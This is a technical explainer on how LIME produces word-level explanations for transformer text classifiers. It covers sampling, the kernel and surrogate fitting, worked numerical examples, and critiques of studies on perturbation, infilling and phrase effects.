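# What goes wrong when LIME is used to explain transformer text classifiers

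## How does LIME explain a text classifier's decision?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning classifier. For a text classifier, LIME makes thousands of copies of the input text with random words removed, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs. This linear model, called the surrogate, has one coefficient for each word. The user sees the words with the largest coefficients, usually as coloured highlights in the text or as a bar chart.

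*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME as a way to help people decide whether to trust a particular prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it. Accuracy on held-out data can be a poor guide to the second decision. In one example, a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a neural network, separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects.

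LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Local" means that the surrogate has to match the classifier only in the neighbourhood of the text being explained. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can run on any classifier. This generality helped make it popular. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited the 2016 LIME paper by January 2025.

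In the original experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and support vector machines on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, all represented as bags of words, which record the words in a text but not their order. They also trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on the average of the words' embedding vectors, which ignores order too. The only deep network in the paper, Google's Inception, classified images.

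"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the classifier actually used. The test limited logistic regression and decision trees to at most ten words per text, so the words they used were known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for small classifiers built on separate words, but much weaker evidence for BERT, which appeared two years later, and the other transformers that now do most text classification.

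### What a transformer classifier computes

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 for BERT). Common words have their own tokens, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into subwords, so "lacklustre" may become three or four tokens. The network then converts each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds information about the token's position. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore give the network different inputs, although their bags of words are identical.

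The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT, and in each layer they mix by a mechanism called attention. For every token $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Attention replaces the token's vector by a weighted average of all the value vectors:

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})}$$

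where $m$ is the length of the key vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. This is how the effect of one word comes to depend on the others: "great" can push a review towards the positive class in "great cast" and do something quite different in "great waste". It also means that deleting a single word changes the vectors of all the words that remain.

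Every transformer text classifier has a limit on the number of tokens it reads (512 for BERT). Software usually cuts off anything past the limit, so when LIME deletes words near the start of a long text, the classifier can end up reading later words that were cut off from the original.

At the end the network produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_C$ into probabilities that sum to one:

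$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

With two classes, logits of −0.7 for "positive" and 0.7 for "negative" give probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. LIME normally works with these probabilities and explains one class at a time, so it treats the whole transformer as a function $f$ that takes a text and returns a single number between 0 and 1.

### Making the perturbed copies

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure using $\xi$ for the text and $d$ for the number of distinct words in it, and this report does the same. LIME splits the text into words itself rather than using the classifier's tokens. By default, it splits at any character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "well-made" counts as two words and "don't" as "don" and "t".

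To make one perturbed copy, LIME draws a number $s$ uniformly from 1 to $d$ and removes $s$ distinct words from the text, with every set of $s$ words equally likely. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times and is chosen, all ten disappear. LIME records the result as a vector $z_i$ of $d$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for every word that is still there, and runs the classifier on the copy to get the output $y_i$. It repeats this $n$ times, where $n$ is the perturbation budget.

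LIME draws the number of words to remove before choosing which ones, so copies that have lost 3% of their words are as common as copies that have lost 50% or 97%, and one copy in $d$ has no words left. If LIME instead tossed a coin for each word, nearly every copy of a long text would have lost about half its words.

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed classifiers that work on TF-IDF vectors (word counts weighted to favour rare words). They write the output as $f(\phi(x_i))$, where $x_i$ is the copy and $\phi$ converts it into such a vector. With a transformer, the tokenizer replaces $\phi$, but the sampling, weighting and regression do not change.

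### How local is "local"?

LIME does not treat all copies alike. A proximity kernel gives each copy a weight $\pi_i$, which is smaller the more words the copy has lost:

$$\pi_i = e^{-d_{\cos}(\mathbf{1},\, z_i)^2 / (2\nu^2)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, which stands for the unaltered text, $d_{\cos}$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\nu$ is the bandwidth, which controls how fast the weight falls off. The cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{1}$ and a vector with $d-s$ ones is $\sqrt{(d-s)/d}$. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight therefore depends only on the fraction of words missing, $t = s/d$:

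$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(\frac{-(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

At the default bandwidth, $\nu = 0.25$, a copy that has lost 10% of its words gets a weight of about 0.98. A copy that has lost half of them still gets 0.50, and the weight drops to 0.02 only when 90% are gone. The "local" neighbourhood therefore includes texts with half their words missing. In a long text, all values of $t$ are about equally common, so integrating $\psi$ over $t$ shows how the total weight is distributed. Copies that have lost more than a quarter of their words hold about 52% of it, and those that have lost more than half hold about 18%.

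The kernel's weights also don't depend on the meaning of the removed words, so a copy missing "the" gets the same weight as a copy missing "not".

Mardaoui and Garreau find the default kernel bandwidth unsatisfactory in many respects, but they know of no principled way to set it. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, so whether the word counted against the class or in favour of it depended on a setting that most users never change.

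(Readers who compare sources will find other versions of the kernel. The formula in the 2016 paper has no factor of 2, and the general account by Knab and colleagues uses Euclidean distance. The version above is the default for text.)

### Fitting the surrogate

With copies, outputs and weights in hand, LIME fits the surrogate by weighted ridge regression. It looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

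$$\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_i (y_i - \beta \cdot z_i)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, with near copies counting more than distant ones. The second term discourages large coefficients. One component of $\beta$ is an intercept (with a matching constant 1 in $z_i$), and the others are the word weights, one for each distinct word. A word weight of 0.3 means that, across the copies, the probability is about 0.3 higher when the word is present, other words being equal.

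The ridge penalty has little effect for short texts. Mardaoui and Garreau note that $\lambda$ is 1 by default, while the first term of the objective grows with $n$, which is 5,000. For documents with a few dozen distinct words, they set $\lambda$ to zero, which does not meaningfully change the explanation.

They then prove that the word weights settle around fixed values as $n$ grows, although the $n$ that their proof requires is enormous for long texts. They also give a formula for those values. Write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over LIME's random draws, and let $\alpha_0 = \mathbb{E}[\pi]$ and $\alpha_p = \mathbb{E}[\pi z_1 \cdots z_p]$, the average of the kernel weight counted only over copies that keep $p$ given words. With $f$ now short for the classifier's output on the copy, the limiting weight of word $j$ is

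$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\Big\{\sigma_1 \mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2 \mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]\Big\}$$

with the constants

$$c_d = \alpha_0\big(\alpha_1 + (d-1)\alpha_2\big) - d\alpha_1^2, \qquad \sigma_1 = -\alpha_1,$$

$$\sigma_3 = \dfrac{\alpha_1^2 - \alpha_0\alpha_2}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}, \qquad \sigma_2 = \sigma_3 + \dfrac{c_d}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}.$$

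The constants depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. The explanation depends on the classifier only through its average output over all copies, over the copies that keep word $j$, and, for each other word, over the copies that keep that word. In particular, the classifier's output on the unaltered text has almost no effect, as a small example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "great cast, great waste" a 0.20 probability of being positive. The review has three distinct words, so there are only seven different perturbed copies. The outputs in the last column are invented, but a transformer might produce similar ones.

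| Words removed | What the classifier reads | Copies out of 5,000 | Kernel weight | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | cast, waste | 556 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| cast | great, great waste | 556 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| waste | great cast, great | 556 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| great, cast | , waste | 556 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| great, waste | cast, | 556 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| cast, waste | great, great | 556 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
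| all three | , | 1,667 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

LIME deletes only words, so the commas remain in every copy. Because the text is so short, a third of the copies contain no words, but the kernel gives these too little weight to distort the explanation.

For $d = 3$ and $\nu = 0.25$ the averages are $\alpha_0 = 0.3346$, $\alpha_1 = 0.1964$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.0849$. They give $c_d = 0.00682$, $\sigma_1 = -0.1964$, $\sigma_2 = 0.1523$ and $\sigma_3 = 0.0911$. From the table, $\mathbb{E}[\pi f]$ is 0.1595. Over copies that keep "great" the average is 0.1350, and for "cast" and "waste" together it comes to 0.1416. The weight of "great" is then

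$$\frac{-0.1964 \times 0.1595 + 0.1523 \times 0.1350 + 0.0911 \times 0.1416}{0.00682} \approx 0.31$$

The same calculation gives 0.06 for "cast" and −0.58 for "waste", with an intercept of 0.60. A top-k list contains the $k$ words with the largest weights, ignoring sign. With $k = 2$, the user would see "waste" as strong evidence against the positive class and "great" as evidence for it.

These weights don't match how much each word affects the classifier's score for the actual review. Removing "great" lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.10, but LIME gives the word a weight three times as large as that change. The surrogate has only one weight per word, so it has to average the effect of "great" across copies with and without "waste". The effect is much larger without "waste", where adding "great" raises the score from 0.55 for "cast" alone to 0.98 for "great cast, great". LIME understates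 the effect of "waste", giving it a weight of 0.58 when removing it changes the probability by 0.78.

The surrogate also gets the review itself wrong. It predicts 0.60 + 0.31 + 0.06 − 0.58 = 0.39 for the full text, nearly double the true 0.20. Its $R^2$, the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that it accounts for, is nevertheless about 0.99. This is possible because the unaltered review is only one of 5,000 rows of data. A high $R^2$ means that the surrogate fits the perturbed copies well, but the surrogate can still fit the text that the user asked about poorly. A three-word text exaggerates the problem, because even its nearest copies have lost a third of their words, whereas the nearest copies of a hundred-word text have lost only one word.

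### What the package does unless told otherwise

Most people run LIME through its Python package and keep most of its default settings. According to the LIME documentation, the text explainer makes 5,000 copies, shows up to 10 words and uses a kernel width of 25 by default. This width is equivalent to the bandwidth of 0.25 above because the package multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before applying the kernel.

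If the user names no class, the LIME package explains class number 1, which is not necessarily the class that the classifier predicted. The package counts from zero, so this is the second class in the list. With two classes, this does little harm. The formula for the word weights is linear in $f$, and the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so an explanation of either class is an explanation of the other with the signs reversed. With more than two classes, reversing the signs no longer turns an explanation of one class into an explanation of another. Suppose a news classifier has the classes world, sport, business and science, in that order. By default, LIME will explain the probability of "sport" for every article, including one that the classifier labelled as science with near certainty. To explain the predicted class, the user has to set the option `top_labels`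 to 1.

LIME takes an extra step to choose which words to display. Ribeiro and colleagues picked $K$ words with the Lasso, a regression method that drives most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those words by least squares. If the user asks for six words or fewer, the package instead adds words to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the word that most improves the fit. If the user asks for more (the default is 10), it fits all the words together and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In both cases it then refits the surrogate using only the selected words and displays the resulting weights. Mardaoui and Garreau leave the selection step out of their analysis, so their formula strictly describes the surrogate fitted to all the words.

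The package also returns the surrogate's $R^2$ and its prediction for the original text, so a user can check for a gap like the one in the worked example. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended showing users an estimate of faithfulness for this reason. They conceded that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### Deletion and masking

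Everything so far describes deletion mode, in which LIME removes every occurrence of a word and closes the gap. In masking mode, LIME instead treats each word position as a separate feature and replaces the word there with a placeholder. "Great cast, great waste" then has four features, and each "great" gets its own weight. That would suit this review, because the first "great" is praise and the second is part of a criticism.

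The LIME documentation tells users to turn deletion mode off only if the classifier uses word order in some way. Transformers do, so by this advice masking mode is the right one for BERT and similar models. However, LIME uses deletion mode unless the user changes the setting.

Masking has its own problem, because something must replace the masked word. The package's default placeholder is the string "UNKWORDZ". BERT's vocabulary has no entry for it, so the tokenizer splits it into meaningless fragments, which the classifier processes as part of the review.

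The Python library ferret, which collects explanation methods for transformers, gets around this by running LIME on tokens instead of words. It replaces "UNKWORDZ" with the tokenizer's mask token, which appeared throughout BERT's training, when the model learned to predict masked words. It also sets the number of copies to the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000, so a text of 20 tokens gets 400 copies. However, LIME can still mask the special markers that the tokenizer puts at the start and end of a text, and ferret only sets their scores to zero afterwards.

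Choosing ferret's option to remove tokens instead of masking them raises an error, because the developers had not yet decided how to handle a copy with no tokens left. According to a comment in the code, a transformer gives different results for masked and removed tokens. LIME can therefore produce two different explanations for the same classifier and text, depending on whether it masks or removes tokens.

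## Can a transformer's response to broken sentences explain its response to the real one?

Most of the copies LIME makes by deleting or masking words are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary reviews may behave strangely on a review with half its words missing, yet LIME builds its explanation almost entirely from the classifier's outputs on such copies.

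This does little harm with a bag-of-words classifier. The simplest kind computes the score

$$b + \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs, $w_j$ is the weight that the classifier learned for it, and $b$ is a constant. Deleting word $j$ subtracts $w_j c_j$ and leaves the rest of the sum alone, whatever other words are missing. A sentence without its verb is just a slightly smaller bag. (This stops being true if the classifier also counts pairs of neighbouring words, because deletion creates new pairs.)

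Deleting a word changes how a transformer represents the words that remain. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) illustrates this with the sentence "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like bananas". A transformer can give the two occurrences of "flies" different vectors. If LIME deletes "fruit", the second half becomes "flies like bananas", which could be about flying. LIME still records a 1 for "flies", the same as for the original sentence, and counts any change in the output towards the weight of "fruit".

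### A perfect classifier with a bad explanation

To isolate the problem, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical classifier in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. It identifies the sentiment of every natural text correctly but predicts the opposite sentiment when a text has no verb. If the input is "The food was nice," the classifier gets it right but misclassifies any copy without "was."

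Suppose the probability of "positive" is 1 when both "nice" and "was" are present, 0 when "nice" is present without "was", and 0.5 when "nice" is missing. With the default bandwidth and no ridge penalty, LIME would give "was" a weight of 0.64, "nice" 0.14, and "the" and "food" −0.08 each. "Was" would therefore get more than four times the weight of "nice", the word that makes the sentence positive.

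LIME has made no arithmetical mistake. The classifier really does depend on "was" across the perturbed copies, and the defect is the classifier's own. But by assumption no natural text triggers the defect, so a user who wants to know why the classifier called this review positive gets an answer about inputs that it will never meet in use. (Real reviews do sometimes lack verbs. "Great cast, great waste" has none.)

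Real classifiers are less extreme. Rychener and colleagues did find that deleting random words shifts BERT's internal representation of a text more than deleting a whole sentence does, but a shifted representation doesn't necessarily produce a misleading output.

### How accurate are classifiers on LIME's copies?

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compares the accuracy of BERT classifiers on intact texts, on texts missing one word, and on LIME's copies, which lose half their words on average. The three tasks were classifying sentiment in film reviews (SST), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (e-SNLI), and deciding whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct (MultiRC).

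| Task | Intact text | One word deleted | LIME's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 88% | 84% | 71% |
| e-SNLI | 91% | 86% | 65% |
| MultiRC | 69% | 68% | 51% |

Pham and colleagues take the large drops in the last column as a sign that LIME's copies are far off-distribution. However, accuracy also falls because deletion removes the evidence. Nobody can tell whether "the food was" comes from a positive review. Suppose, crudely, that one word decides each SST example and that LIME deletes it half the time. A classifier that kept its 88% accuracy when the word was present, and guessed when it was missing, would score 69%, slightly less than BERT's 71%. The same calculation for e-SNLI, which has three classes, gives 62%, against BERT's 65%. BERT is clearly worse than this estimate only on MultiRC (51% against about 60%). So broken text may seriously confuse BERT, but on two of the three tasks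 the lost evidence alone could explain the drops.

The middle column is more informative. Classifiers still work well with one word missing, so any harm to the explanation must come mostly from the heavily damaged copies, to which LIME's default kernel still gives considerable weight.

### Confident predictions on a broken clinical note

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in hospital records. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median, using 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones.

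They then wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain, and used LIME to make 500 perturbed copies. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for "long stay". Some of these had only 10 tokens. One copy that scored 0.778 begins "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease". It keeps 16 of the note's 37 words and omits the shortness of breath, the raised troponin and the plan to admit the patient.

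Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in explanation by perturbation. The result is suggestive but doesn't establish such a flaw, because they do not report the classifier's score for the intact note. If the intact note scored 0.8, a score of 0.778 for the broken copy would mean only that the missing words mattered little to this classifier. The broken copy still contains "diabetes", "chronic", "disease" and "nitroglycerin", and a classifier that reacts to such words one by one would be confident with or without grammar. LIME's explanation of such a classifier could be quite accurate.

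A better test would be to rewrite each broken copy as a fluent note containing the same facts, then compare the classifier's scores for the two. Similar scores would mean that the broken grammar was not distorting the results, while different scores would mean that LIME was measuring the classifier's reaction to the broken grammar.

Every patient in the training data had kidney stones, but the artificial patient has chest pain and a suspected heart problem. The note is therefore off-distribution before LIME deletes any words, which may also explain some of the odd behaviour.

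In another experiment, Miok and colleagues took 20 real summaries and removed LIME's top ten tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Confidence in the predicted class usually fell sharply after one or two removals and hardly changed after three or four. Removing random tokens caused a more gradual decline. Miok and colleagues conclude that users who examine the whole list will read too much into its lower half, which also contained many function words and formatting marks.

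This result also supports LIME. The summaries run from hundreds of tokens to over a thousand, so removing one or two leaves the text nearly intact. LIME learned its weights mostly from heavily damaged copies, yet the words it ranked highest still mattered in the nearly intact text.

A test that deletes words favours explanation methods that also delete words. Pham and colleagues showed this by comparing methods that score a word by deleting it with methods that score it by replacing it with BERT's suggestions. On SST, deletion did better when the test deleted the top-ranked words, and replacement did better when the test replaced them. The removal curves therefore show that LIME predicts the effect of further deletions, but not that it has found the words that would matter under other changes, such as an edit by the patient's doctor.

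### Filling the gaps with BERT

If broken text is the problem, an obvious repair is to put plausible words in the gaps. Harbecke's method, OLM, was an early version: it removes a word and uses a language model to suggest replacements. Input marginalization, a similar method that Pham and colleagues examined in detail, averages over the suggestions. In terms of plain probabilities (the method itself uses log-odds), the score of word $i$ is

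$$a_i = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ in the gap, and $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability that BERT gives to $w$ there.

The trouble is that BERT often suggests the word that was there before. Since the probabilities sum to one, the original word's term cancels:

$$a_i = \sum_{w \neq x_i} p(w \mid x_{-i})\,\big(f(x) - f(x_{-i}, w)\big)$$

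The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the absolute value of $a_i$ cannot exceed $1 - p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the score of "hot" can be at most 0.0003 for any classifier. Pham and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times. The scores of "hot" and "air" stayed near zero each time.

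Predictable words are common. When one word was missing, BERT recovered the exact word 49% of the time on SST and 65% on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deleting one word.

Infilling seems more promising for LIME, because LIME's copies are much more damaged. Pham and colleagues generated 1,000 LIME copies of each text and had BERT fill every gap with the most likely word. They compared this version with ordinary LIME using ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They explained every example in SST-2 (the two-class version of SST, which includes short phrases), deleted the highest-ranked words from the training and test data, trained five new classifiers on what was left, and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the explanation had found more informative words. Retraining ensures that the new classifiers have learned from text with gaps.

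Without any deletions, accuracy was 92.6%. The table gives the accuracy after retraining, with deletion of random words as a baseline.

| Share of words deleted | Random words | LIME | LIME with BERT infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.2% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 87.8% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

Using LIME accounts for most of the fall in accuracy, and infilling lowers it by another 1.5 to 6.6 points. When Pham and colleagues replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions instead of deleting them, infilling's advantage was 4.0, 3.0 and 0.1 points. They call the improvement slight but consistent, which seems fair.

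In the LIME column, though, accuracy oddly rises from 75.3% to 77.5% when more of the supposedly important words are removed. Perhaps the pattern of deletions gives the new classifiers a clue about the label. ROAR also tests whether words are informative to a newly trained classifier, which might use different words from the classifier that LIME explained.

Infilling did not bring LIME's explanations closer to human judgement. Their F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) against the words people had highlighted in SST fell from 0.568 to 0.557. This comparison doesn't test faithfulness, since a classifier may use words that people would never highlight.

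### Copies written by a large language model

Two recent methods use a large language model to write the neighbouring texts. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, object that LIME's copies contain no words from outside the original text, may be incoherent, and may all fall into one class. LLiMe uses the classifier's outputs to guide the language model so that the new texts cover every class involved. It also proposes edits that would change the prediction.

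Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that such free rewriting changes too much at once. If a paraphrase alters the syntax, tone and vocabulary together, a linear model can't separate their effects on the output. LIME-LLM therefore selects a set of words to mask, and the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments) must fill only those positions and leave all other words unchanged. LIME-LLM makes 20 copies of each text. In half of them, the replacements are meant to preserve the predicted class, and in the other half they are meant to push the text towards a different class.

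Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (grammatical and ungrammatical sentences). Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The score is ROC-AUC, the chance that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random rankings get 0.5. The baselines included SHAP, which also removes words but uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among them, and Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals.

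| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on all three, and Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%. But the LIME scores look wrong. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA is far below chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's score. If ungrammatical copies merely gave "no signal" on CoLA, as Mihaila and colleagues suggest, LIME should score about 0.5.

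One possible cause is that the package explains class 1 by default. In CoLA's usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable", and every CoLA sentence in this test is unacceptable, so the default would reverse the sign of every weight. On SST-2, where the sample is balanced between positive and negative texts, it would reverse about half the explanations and pull the average towards 0.5, which is close to LIME's score. Mihaila and colleagues used default parameters but do not state which class they explained, so this is only a guess. They also give the default kernel width as 0.75, but the package's default for text is 25. At 0.75, a twenty-word sentence missing one word would get a weight of only about 0.003.

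The LLiMe scores need similar caution because they come from a competitor's experiment and are below chance on every dataset. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because of the language model's safety filters. The comparison with Integrated Gradients is more credible. LIME-LLM scores 0.016 higher on SST-2 and about 0.05 higher on the other two datasets, which are modest gains given that each dataset has 50 texts.

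### What the replacement words bring with them

Mihaila and colleagues concede that a language model often has to change a whole phrase to keep a sentence fluent, so the importance is spread over the phrase instead of being assigned to one word. The effect appears in a second measure, PR-AUC, which penalises highlighting too many words. LIME-LLM scores 0.425 on SST-2, behind Integrated Gradients at 0.483 and SHAP at 0.455.

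A bigger concern is that the explanation now depends on two models, the classifier and the language model that fills the gaps. When Mihaila and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, the SST-2 score fell from 0.681 to 0.578. With Gemini 3 Flash, the SST-2 score was 0.682, but the CoLA score fell from 0.598 to 0.544. The classifier and texts did not change, so these differences come from how each language model fills gaps.

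LIME-LLM also builds the language model's assumptions about which words matter into the explanation before the classifier has processed a single copy. To change the class, it preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms. Testing against human annotations can't expose the problem, because the language model probably selects much the same words as a person would. If a classifier relied on something irrelevant, like the message headers in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, LIME-LLM could still produce a sensible-looking explanation.

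The replacement word can also influence the prediction. Suppose a review scores 0.02 for "positive" with "terrible" in it, 0.50 with the word deleted, and 0.98 with "great" in its place. The effect attributed to "terrible" is 0.48 when it is deleted and 0.96 when it is replaced with "great", but half of the larger effect comes from "great", which was never in the review.

A replacement word can also hide the original word's effect by supplying similar evidence. In "The food was nice", a language model will probably fill the last position with "good" or "delicious". The perfect classifier from the thought experiment then still outputs "positive", so "nice" gets a weight near zero even though it carries the sentiment. Infilling does remove the spurious weight that deletion gave "was", because it puts a verb back in that position.

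Deletion compares a word with a gap, while infilling compares it with whatever a language model predicts in that position. Neither comparison is uniquely correct, so a user cannot interpret a LIME word weight without knowing which one produced it.

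## Why does LIME highlight scattered words instead of phrases?

LIME's surrogate model is a sum with one term per word, so it cannot represent a phrase. If a classifier responds to "chronic kidney disease" as a unit, LIME divides that response among "chronic", "kidney" and "disease". It then shows only the words with the largest weights, which may include one word of the phrase or none.

The surrogate predicts $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$ for a perturbed copy. This sum has no term such as $z_1 z_2$ for two words that matter together, and it doesn't encode word positions. LIME also ignores position when it chooses words to remove, and the proximity kernel depends only on how many are removed. Word order therefore affects the explanation only through the classifier's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes LIME as a general additive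 surrogate method, in which a different kernel or way of removing words gives different weights but the explanation is still a sum.

Deletion mode loses more information than masking mode because it gives all occurrences of a word a single weight. Suppose a review contains both "not good" and "not boring". LIME removes both occurrences of "not" together, and if their effects on the classifier cancel out, "not" gets a weight near zero even though each occurrence matters. Masking mode gives each occurrence its own weight, but the surrogate still has no term for "not" and "good" together.

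The LIME package fits a linear surrogate by default, but LIME doesn't require one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes decision trees as a typical alternative. A tree can split on "not" and then on "good", so it can represent the combination. Another option is to add a term for every pair of words, but a text with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, nearly as many as the 5,000 copies of the text that LIME makes by default.

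*SPEX* (2025) introduces a method that makes interactions practical to compute by assuming that only a few matter. The method works with more than 1,000 features and gave more faithful explanations than competing methods on one sentiment dataset and two question-answering datasets. It can fail if the classifier uses many interactions at once, and people can be slow to understand a list of interactions.

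### How LIME dilutes a phrase

The loss is easiest to calculate for a classifier that outputs 1 if a copy contains all $p$ words of a phrase, and 0 otherwise. We assume that the text is long, that the phrase's words are distinct and occur nowhere else, and that LIME makes so many copies that sampling noise is negligible. We also assume no ridge penalty and a kernel so wide that all copies count equally.

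In copies of a long text that keep a fraction $u$ of the words, each word is present with probability $u$, almost independently of the others. Adding a phrase word raises the output from 0 to 1 if the other $p-1$ words of the phrase are present, which happens with probability $u^{p-1}$, and otherwise has no effect. Its average effect in these copies is therefore $u^{p-1}$.

The regression then averages over all values of $u$. It gives each value an influence proportional to $u(1-u)$, because copies that keep nearly everything, or almost nothing, offer few comparisons between having the word and lacking it. LIME draws the number of missing words uniformly, so the weight of each phrase word is

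$$\beta = \frac{\int_0^1 u^{p-1}\,u(1-u)\,du}{\int_0^1 u(1-u)\,du} = \frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

This agrees with a result by Mardaoui and Garreau, who worked out the word weights for exactly this kind of classifier. Subtracting their formula for a word outside the phrase from their formula for a word inside it leaves

$$\beta_{\text{in}} - \beta_{\text{out}} = \frac{\alpha_p - \alpha_{p+1}}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}$$

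For an infinitely wide kernel, they show that $\alpha_p = (d-p)/((p+1)d)$. The text length $d$ then cancels out of the difference, which is exactly $6/((p+1)(p+2))$. They also show that words outside the phrase get weights of order $1/d$, so in a long text the difference is nearly equal to the phrase word's own weight.

The default kernel is narrower and gives more weight to copies that keep most of the phrase, so it dilutes the phrase less. The third column of this table shows the results with the kernel included in both integrals.

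| Words in the phrase | Weight per word, very wide kernel | Weight per word, default kernel | Sum over the phrase, default kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.18 |

When a five-word phrase completely determines the output, each of its words thus gets less than a quarter of the weight that a single decisive word would get. A user who saw all the weights and knew where the phrase was could still add them up and get about the right total, as the last column shows. The top-k list makes this impossible because it ranks words individually and leaves out those below the cutoff.

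Suppose a classifier gives a long film review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The phrase "I want my money back" contributes 0.50 when all five of its words are present, and the words "slow", "clumsy" and "overlong" contribute 0.15 each. LIME's weights are linear in the classifier, so LIME's explanation of the total is the sum of its explanations of each contribution. At the default bandwidth, each of the three adjectives gets a weight of 0.15, and each word of the phrase gets 0.12.

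A list of five words will therefore contain all three adjectives and two words from the phrase. The phrase's words are tied, so which two appear depends on sampling noise, and the user may see "slow, clumsy, overlong, my, back". Yet deleting any one word of the phrase from the actual review would lower the probability by 0.50, more than three times as much as deleting "slow".

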